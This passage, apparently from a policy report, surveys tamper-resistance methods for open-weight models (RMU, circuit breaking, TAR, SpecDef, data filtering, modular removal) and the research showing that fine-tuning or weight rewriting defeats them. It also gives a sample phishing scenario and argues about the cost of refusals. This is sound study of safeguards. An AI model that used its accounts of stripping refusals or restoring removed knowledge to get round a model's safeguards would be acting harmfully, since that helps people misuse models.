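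Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so a model can run without anyone decrypting its weights. A developer could publish an encrypted model but keep the ability to encrypt inputs for it, so every user would have to go through the developer. Casper and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of Llama 3 70B. They also consider splitting a model so that the user runs part of it and the developer's server runs the rest. This slows the model down because the two computers must communicate for every piece of text, and if the developer's part is small, an attacker may be able to reconstruct it.

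All these schemes resemble deployment more than release, because they withhold usable weights from the user. Whoever controls the keys or the server can still refuse service, as the operator of a hosted model can. Casper and colleagues say that such arrangements are not open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently, but that they might be useful as a stage before a full release. Users would also lose some of the benefits of open weights. A researcher who studies how a model works internally has to read the weights, and a company would need permission to fine-tune a locked model.

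Chips that run only approved models could in principle enforce restrictions even when the weights are readable. If every powerful chip checked what it was running, the holder of a forbidden model would have no powerful chip to run it on. Gomes supports a design called FlexHEG, which would put a tamper-proof enclosure and a rule-checking processor into AI chips. The rules could change over time, and states could set them jointly.

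Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use would stay outside the scheme for years, and that it would depend on a few manufacturers, chiefly Nvidia and TSMC. Computers without an internet connection would need permits that expire and must be renewed. Gomes suggests that rules for new chips could cover a growing share of the total, much as countries gradually phased out leaded petrol. The comparison is weak for open weights because, although pollution falls as old cars leave the road, a single group with unchecked chips can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone else with such chips to use.

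Gomes's starting rules would not close that gap. One would require chips to log training runs above a set size, but Gomes also says the most dangerous modifications need negligible computing power, so those would go unlogged. Another rule would tie each of the most capable models to registered installations to prevent unauthorised copying. If that rule worked, nobody could freely download and run those models, so they would no longer be open-weight.

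## Training a model to resist modification

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without its filters, but its trained refusals are part of the weights. Researchers call the difficulty of training those refusals out tamper resistance, and usually measure it in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Each step takes little computing time. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.9 billion weights for about 10,000 steps in 17 hours on two high-end chips, so 500 steps would have taken less than an hour.

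### What refusal training changes

To train refusals, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a polite refusal, and fine-tunes the model until the refusal is the most likely reply. Many developers also have people compare safe and unsafe replies, then train the model towards the replies those people preferred. Both methods score only the output, so the measured error is small whenever the model declines, regardless of the computation that led to the refusal. Neither method pushes the model to forget chemistry, and the model needs some chemistry to recognise which questions it should decline.

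*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) explains that refusal training adds activations that lead to a refusal but leaves in place those that lead to a harmful answer, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with refusal training, complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when the testers asked directly and with 91.2% in their hardest test. The testers had not taught the model anything in between, so it could already write those answers.

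Fine-tuning generally seems to work this way. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay as they were. Refusals are so easy to remove because the model already has the chemistry knowledge, and fine-tuning only has to change which requests it answers.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove the knowledge itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used unlearning method and a test for it. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They cover expert knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but is not itself dangerous. Random guessing scores 25%.

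The method is called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. The developer prepares one collection of text on the subject to be forgotten and another of ordinary text, and picks a few neighbouring layers of the model (a layer is one stage of the calculation). When the model reads text from the first collection, training pushes the activations in those layers towards a random list of numbers chosen in advance. If h(x) is the list of activations for a text x, u is the random list and α is a large constant, training tries to shrink the distance

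‖h(x) − αu‖

Later layers then receive noise instead of an analysis of the text. For ordinary text, training penalises any change in the activations, to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. This separates harmful from harmless knowledge imperfectly. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though the two kinds of knowledge overlap inside the model.

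RMU works well against someone who can only ask the model questions. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The model's score on biosecurity questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, while its score on unrelated subjects fell only from 67.3% to 65.8%. They then fine-tuned the treated model in up to 26 ways, and the biosecurity score rose back to 64.9% on average, so most of the knowledge had evidently remained in the weights.

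### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues developed circuit breaking from RMU. It also changes the activations that harmful text produces, but it doesn't need a random target. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy alongside it. Both copies read the same text, and training compares their activations, r₀(x) in the original and r(x) in the new copy. For harmful text, the quantity to reduce is

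max(0, cos(r₀(x), r(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the new model's activations away from the ones that used to produce the harmful answer until they are perpendicular. For ordinary text, training reduces the distance ‖r₀(x) − r(x)‖, which keeps the two copies alike. Training starts with all the weight on redirecting harmful activity and ends with the two aims weighted equally.

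The developer has to choose the training examples carefully, because a model that already refuses harmful requests will respond to one with the activations of a refusal, and training would then damage those. Zou and colleagues avoided this by deleting the requests and keeping only the harmful answers. They also added examples of proper refusals to the ordinary text so that the model would keep refusing. When the finished model starts on a harmful answer, its activations are disrupted and the text becomes incoherent or a refusal.

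Circuit breaking reduced average compliance across ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's score on a conversation test barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. None of those tests altered the weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model and tested it again, 84.8% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. An operator who keeps the weights private therefore has good reason to use circuit breaking, but on this evidence it does not make refusals in a released model more durable.

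### Training against simulated modification

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a training method called TAR (tampering attack resistance) that, unlike RMU and circuit breaking, accounts for what a later holder might do to the weights. It repeatedly modifies a copy of the model as a hostile holder might, then adjusts the original so that the same modification would be less effective.

Let w be the weights that the developer will release and Δ(w) the change that a simulated modification makes to them. The developer looks for the w that minimises

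λ₁ · E[H(w + Δ(w))] + λ₂ · K(w)

H measures harm after modification and is low when the modified model is still useless for the forbidden subject. E means the average over many simulated modifications. K measures damage to the model's ordinary work and is low when the unmodified released model still predicts ordinary text well and has much the same activations as before. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each aim counts. For biosecurity, λ₁ was four times λ₂.

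The problem has two levels because Δ depends on w. At the inner level, the simulated holder searches for the change that best restores the harmful ability. At the outer level, the developer searches for weights from which even the best change restores little of it. Without the second term, a developer could achieve perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the model with random numbers.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard such as unlearning. In each round of training, the computer then picks a type of modification and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. It measures how harmful the copy has become and works out which adjustment to the copy's weights would reduce the harm. It applies that adjustment to the original weights, together with another that protects ordinary performance. An exact calculation would include how each of the 64 steps would have changed if the starting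 weights had been slightly different. That would take far too much computation, so the method treats Δ, the total change from those steps, as fixed. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds for each of the three subjects.

The choice of H mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to maximize the modified model's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few inner steps, but the simulated holder then recovered quickly. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the modified model spread its guesses evenly over all possible next words. With this change, the simulated holder made little progress at any point in the 64 steps.

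The scores below are percentages on the WMDP questions, before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives the score on unrelated subjects for the unprotected model and for TAR.

| Subject | Unprotected | RMU, before → after | TAR, before → after | Unrelated subjects, unprotected → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
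| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

After fine-tuning that usually lasted 500 steps, models trained with TAR still scored close to random guessing in chemistry and cybersecurity and not far above it in biology. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a lot to ask a developer to accept when its competitors don't. It was much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge. In a separate experiment on refusals, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that protection was less consistent against types of fine-tuning that the training had not simulated.

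### How the methods hold up

The developers ran these tests on their own method, and other researchers have been less impressed. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and concluded that people could consistently undo existing techniques within "several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer". In their abstract, they put the limit at a few dozen steps for safeguards added after the main training. They left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier testers had found that it made models less fluent.

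*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison. It counts how many training steps different versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama model needed, at five training speeds, to score above 60% on the biosecurity questions. At the four faster speeds, the unprotected model, which started at 48%, took 10 to 30 steps. Models treated with RMU or circuit breaking started at about 25% and took 23 to 40. The TAR model took 66 to 126, roughly three to seven times as many as the unprotected model. At the slowest speed, it stayed at or below 60% for all 510 steps, but anyone retraining the model can choose a faster speed. TAR makes a measurable difference, but on a model of this size the difference amounts to minutes of computing.

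Researchers have measured tamper resistance in incompatible ways. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, say that papers differ in the modifications they test, the kind of holder they assume and the scores they report. They compared four well-known defences and found no standard evaluation common to all four. They also cite Casper and colleagues' observation that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred.

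TamperBench is an attempt at a common test of resistance to modification. It put 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, through nine kinds of modification, some malicious and some well-meant. For each combination of model and modification, software tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general ability test by more than 10%. This limit matters because a modified model may answer any request but no longer be able to answer usefully. When the search ignored the limit, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

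TamperBench scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one modification. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended, but even before modification the defended model scored about 0.18 on the general test, against 0.45 for the undefended one. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences afresh to three models, and none withstood the full set of modifications while keeping the model useful. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but models with 32 and 70 billion were about as easy to modify in preliminary tests, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

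TamperBench measures refusals and excludes methods that aim to deprive a model of knowledge, so it doesn't directly test TAR's best results, which concerned knowledge. It does show that current defences can be of some use against a much weaker modification. When fine-tuning lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, after the testers had tuned Booster for that purpose. This seems closer to a company fine-tuning a model on a large set of documents without checking all of them than to an attack by a determined criminal.

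### Whether theory allows a guarantee

Better methods may come, so it is worth asking whether any method of this kind could guarantee a long delay. Rosati and colleagues approached this through the mathematics of training. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, a long step overshoots and wrecks the model, so whoever is training it has to take short steps and needs more of them. For the best standard method on a well-behaved surface, the number of steps is roughly

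k ≈ √(2Ld²/ε)

where L is the sharpest curvature, d the distance from the released weights to the ones the holder wants, and ε the error the holder will accept. A developer who wants k to be large can try to increase d or L. Increasing d has not worked, because a model that has been through its main training is already close to good weights for most tasks. Trapping the holder in a hollow of the surface isn't practical either, since bad hollows are rare and hard to find. That leaves the curvature.

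SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, rewrites a few of a model's layers so that it gives the same answers but its loss curves far more sharply as the weights change. This took under 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights, and in tests on a smaller model, scores on ordinary tasks changed by about a point at most. At strong enough settings, standard fine-tuning ruined the model at every learning rate they tried. But SpecDef blocks helpful fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

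They then proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who has the weights and understands what the developer did can restore fast training, using computing resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. The proof covers their own method and any other that slows training in this way. When they tried this on a small model protected at the strongest setting, the memory needed rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That increase would inconvenience a hobbyist but would hardly hinder a state. Rosati and colleagues therefore claim guarantees only for "safety", where nobody is trying to defeat the protection and slower training prevents accidents, and not for "security", where somebody is trying to defeat it.

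A developer might hope to escape this limit by removing the harmful information completely instead of slowing its recovery. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even complete removal does not guarantee slow recovery. Suppose a tiny model with weights a and b takes an input x, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs a·b·x, and the forbidden skill is to output x. If a = 0, the output is always 0 whether b is 1 or 0, so neither version reveals anything about x. Yet one training step of size 1 takes the version with b = 1 to a = 1, which gives it the skill perfectly, while the version with b = 0 doesn't change at all. A developer therefore can't tell the two versions apart by checking what information they contain at release. To promise slow recovery, the developer would also have to prove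 something about how the weights respond to training.

The same paper applies this argument to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose developers had left dangerous biology out of the training text. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers. After 293 training steps, it scored 69.3% on its training questions, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They call the original resistance an artefact of how the weights happened to be written down, but their results support a weaker claim. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so rewriting narrowed the gap from about 15 points to 6 but did not close it. They also ran each version only three times, and for far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues did. Still, anyone who certifies a model's resistance has to allow for the possibility that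 someone with the weights will rewrite them before training.

### What a law could require

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make this onerous. A statute that required safeguards nobody could remove would therefore, in effect, ban the release of weights. A statute could, however, set a minimum cost for removal. For example, it might require that an independent tester with a fixed budget and a fixed collection of biology papers be unable to raise a model's score on a named test above a specified level.

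The experiments suggest that such a rule would have to specify how hard testers must try to break a defence, because defences that survived their inventors' tests failed when others searched through more settings. It would also need to set a minimum for ordinary ability, or a model too damaged to be useful would pass. The number of training steps alone would be a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because the way round SpecDef keeps that number low while making each step slower and more memory-intensive. Money or total computing would be better, although a threshold in dollars would need regular revision because computing tends to get cheaper.

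The resistance a legislature could sensibly require has an upper limit. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude any holder willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because such a holder could train an unprotected model instead. Between that limit and the few minutes of delay that current methods provide, the right level depends on whom legislators want to stop. A modest requirement might be enough to keep a bank's engineers from removing refusals by accident, and some existing defences come close to meeting one. Stopping deliberate misuse needs a much higher level, because a single group can publish its modified copy. The threshold would have to exceed what the best-funded likely publisher would spend, and nobody has yet demonstrated a training method that reaches it.

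Even without a new statute, tamper resistance could matter in court. Tamirisa and colleagues, who are computer scientists, note that ordinary tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and suggest that a developer whose model is easy to turn to critical harm may fall short of that standard. The ease of modifying models has become very well documented since 2024, which makes the harm easier to foresee. But a court could hardly fault a developer for omitting a safeguard that doesn't work, so the dispute would probably be about whether it was reasonable to release the weights at all.

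## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training is easy to undo because the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights. If a developer keeps the relevant text out of the training data, the model never learns the subject, so removing its refusals doesn't produce useful answers. Someone who wanted those answers would have to teach the model the subject, which takes much more training than removing refusals and requires text that contains the facts.

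Developers commonly filter training text, but often for reasons other than removing dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues found in a 2025 review that several large developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The best evidence on filtering comes from researchers who trained their own models.

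### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on differently filtered versions of the same text. They trained the unfiltered model on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and worked instructions. Each run took about five days on 128 high-end chips.

The researchers wanted to remove the expert biology that the WMDP questions test from the training data. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on such subjects, then checked whether each term was relevant on its own. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". The researchers treated any document with at least two of these terms as suspect.

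The strong filter discarded every suspect document, which removed 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the later material. In one test, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, so the filter also removed a lot of harmless biology. The weak filter treated the web pages the same way but passed suspect documents in the later material to a trained classifier, which restored many of them and reduced removals there to 4.96%. Even using both stages on all the text added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that the total for every model was 550 billion tokens.

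Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the answer options alone, which were nearly a third of the total. They also ran a second test that hid the options and measured which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

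| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Biology, options hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, and it lost almost no general ability. It still scored ten points above chance when the options were shown, so it had either kept some knowledge or learned to spot plausible answers. The unfiltered model also knew little biology, so the filter could not have prevented much learning.

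### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on an existing collection of 24,453 biology papers. They went through the collection twice, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, the strongest later-stage method they tried. Rosati and colleagues have since shown that rewriting the weights before fine-tuning removes much, but not all, of this resistance.

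The effect of filtering also survived fine-tuning on harmless text. Training on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A bank that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own letters is therefore unlikely to accidentally teach it about viruses.

Having to fine-tune for 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle to someone who means to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the full fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost roughly $50.

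That price assumes the person already has suitable text. The WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training material could become the main obstacle, since a dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. This is plausible, but the first group to succeed could publish its collection or the retrained model.

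Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from sentences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights and often leave out viral data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger ones, and hardly affected their predictions about other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are mostly public, restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing.

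A person may not need to retrain a filtered model to get around the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions, each answerable from the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the summary was placed before the question. Filtered models can therefore use information missing from their training data if it is supplied in the prompt, and many products now let models search the web. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

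O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. That is a fair point about a small model answering one question from one summary, but less reassuring when a model can read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together.

They also tried supplementing the filtered data with documents that another model had rewritten to contain incorrect biology. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' biology scores. They suspect the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

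All of these results come from small models that were not trained as chat assistants and could not compete with other models of their size. The tests measure factual knowledge, but making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, planning and materials. A low score shows that a model lacks some facts an expert would know, but it does not show that the model could not help a criminal.

### What happened with gpt-oss

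OpenAI filtered the training text of a much larger model that it did release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful material, especially on hazardous biology. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

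To test whether halving the biology data in gpt-oss-120b's training had mattered, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared it with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved. They trained both models to stop refusing and gave them biology tests. gpt-oss did no worse than its general ability would predict, as it should have if the cut had worked. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins", but suggested that if halving the biology data weakened the model so little, an attacker who adds more of it may gain little.

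This is stronger evidence against mild filtering than against filtering in general. A fact that appears in a thousand documents will still appear in about five hundred after a developer halves the collection, and a large model may need only a few of them. The comparison is also less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their training text. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effect of filtering depends on how the developer does it, and complain that developers often don't report in model cards how much data they removed. A legislator therefore learns almost nothing from the claim that a developer filtered the training data unless it comes with a figure for how much dangerous material is left or a test of what the model knows.

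### Which harms filtering suits

Based on the results so far, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works poorly against narrow scientific topics and against simple tendencies, such as producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the small share of documents that contain it, but insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model that has read ordinary arguments can probably do it. They cite work by Maini and others in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it. Filtering out a narrow topic may instead fail because a model can infer much of the missing information from related material.

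Hacking is a technical field, but it is hard to separate from programming. Attackers and programmers who write secure software both need to know how a computer manages memory, how programs exchange data and which mistakes let attackers in. A filter thorough enough to stop a model from writing exploits would probably ruin the model as a coding assistant, and coding is one of the main reasons people use these models. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem.

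The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found when a model is supplied with text is also worse here. Someone who wants to break into a program can often give the model the program's code, which contains much of the information the model needs. The model also needs skill at reasoning about code, which the developer wanted it to have.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, included cybersecurity among the subjects they withheld from a model. They withheld research papers on the subject but left general computer code in the training data, and they measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. A model that predicts those papers poorly can still find a flaw in a program.

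### Finer filters and larger models

A document-level filter must either keep or discard an entire article on water-saving farms that contains one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, which the researchers either ignored when adjusting the weights or replaced with a blank.

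Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and kept their scores in subjects unrelated to biology.

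Rathi and Radford found that token removal made a model better at recognising what it should refuse. After refusal training, the model declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

It is uncertain whether the trend continues at the size of today's leading models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are about a seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. In their own tests with deliberately wrong labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

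Researchers also disagree about how model size affects the amount of retraining needed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text. Some newer methods let the model read that text but steer what it learns into a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested one called selective gradient masking. The developer divides the weights into a large group to keep, k, and a small group to cut, c. The model's output for an input x is then

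y = f(x, k, c)

When the training text is about the unwanted subject, the model uses all its weights, but training adjusts only those in c. When the text is clearly about something else, the software sets c to zero, so the model uses only k. When the developer can't classify the text, training adjusts both groups as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets c to zero and releases f(x, k, 0).

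The method works better than filtering when the developer has failed to label some of the text. Once c has started to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes c, so cutting c removes much of what the model learned from that text. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. Retraining it to an ordinary model's level in biology took 92 million tokens. It took the same number after the strictest data filtering, but only 13 million after the unlearning method RMU. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

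Roland and colleagues gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields many versions of the model. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. When half of the training text had no labels, switching modules off worked considerably better than filtering. Their retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They suggest that a developer could cut out the risky modules before publishing the weights and keep the full model for approved users of its own service.

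Both methods have to start at the beginning of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to finished models with a "mixture of experts" design, such as gpt-oss. These models contain many small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues add new experts, train them on the hazardous text while the old ones train on everything else, and teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. They then delete the new experts and use RMU to clean up any hazardous knowledge that remains.

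On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model than those in the other experiments, deleting the experts lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best competing method's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The result is promising, but nobody in that test was trying to restore the knowledge. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer does this fine-tuning with those experts temporarily back in place, where they can absorb hazardous material. A company that downloads the released model won't have those experts, so its fine-tuning might restore more of the knowledge.

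### Missing knowledge and restricted use

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps dangerous knowledge in the model. Training teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when a special marker precedes its reply, and to refuse otherwise. Only the operator's software can put the marker there, and the model still refuses if a user pastes it into a question. This could work well for a hosted model, because the operator decides who gets the marker. But someone who downloads the weights also runs the software, so they can add the marker themselves and get answers to hazardous questions.

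Leaving a subject out of the training data is a safeguard that does not depend on the cooperation of whoever holds the weights. Howard's claim that developers cannot install safeguards in a model is therefore wrong about missing knowledge, although it is right about rules of use. The gap is in every copy of the weights, and it remains even if the holder deletes every filter and trains away every refusal. Derivative models also inherit it unless somebody teaches them the subject, whereas licence restrictions tend to disappear after a few rounds of modification.

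The drawback of leaving knowledge out is that legitimate users lose it too. A vaccine researcher who downloads a model trained without virology gets the same poor answers as someone planning a biological attack. An operator running a complete model could check where the researcher works and switch on the virology module, but a developer who leaves virology out of released weights cannot make an exception for vaccine research. If the researcher restores the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on virology papers and publishes the result, every copy of that model will contain it too.

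## What a model cannot know about how it is used

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. In "AI safety is not a model property", published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even an unmodified model cannot prevent most misuse, because it has no information about what people will do with its answers. With a few exceptions, they wrote, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how somebody will use it.

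### The phishing email

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose a criminal wants to get into a company's network. They pick an employee and learn from her public posts that she has a project due on Friday. They ask a model for a short, friendly email that mentions the deadline and asks her to open a link. Then they add a link to a fake login page, send the email, and collect her password when she types it in.

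The model received only a request for an email, and it wrote one that any colleague might send. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never had access to. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They wrote that none of the steps is malicious by itself, and that the information about how the steps fit together "exists only in the attacker's orchestration code".

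A little probability shows why a cleverer model would not help. After reading a request, the odds that it came from a phisher are

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | phisher) / P(text | honest user)

If phishers and honest users send the same words, reading the request doesn't change the odds that the sender is a phisher. A jailbreak is a different problem, because the request itself is harmful and better training might teach the model to recognise it.

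Making the model stricter stops more phishers only by turning away more legitimate users, while making it more lenient helps more of both groups. Suppose a million people ask for an email of this kind and a thousand of them are phishers. A model that can't tell them apart has to refuse 90% of everybody to stop 90% of the phishers, so it turns away 900 phishers and 899,100 people with ordinary work to do.

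Narayanan and Kapoor gave two more examples. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or catching an infection, and spread the result. Most of their questions would be about general biology, so a model guaranteed never to help them would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist doesn't need the model to write anything false, because they can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false ones did.

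### When refusing everyone is worth it

The essay's title is more sweeping than its text. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their argument mainly to misuse, which includes cheating on homework as well as crime, and said it applied less strongly to accidents and bias. They made exceptions for copyrighted text that a model has memorised and for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They thought it important to train models to refuse requests for such harmful content.

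They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected. A model cannot tell whether the person pictured consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all nudes. They added that many developers refuse all nudes anyway and that this tradeoff is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

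This correction concedes a good deal. A developer can sensibly make a model refuse a whole category of requests, without identifying a single bad user, if

p · H > (1 − p) · B

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, H the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and B the benefit lost by refusing an honest one. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a blanket refusal is worthwhile only when H is more than 999 times B. Full instructions for a nerve agent could easily meet that test, and a reminder about a deadline could not. So the model's ignorance of the user's purpose makes refusals expensive, but it doesn't always make them a mistake.

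The lawyer and AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied similarly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thought they had made some important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings. He added that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

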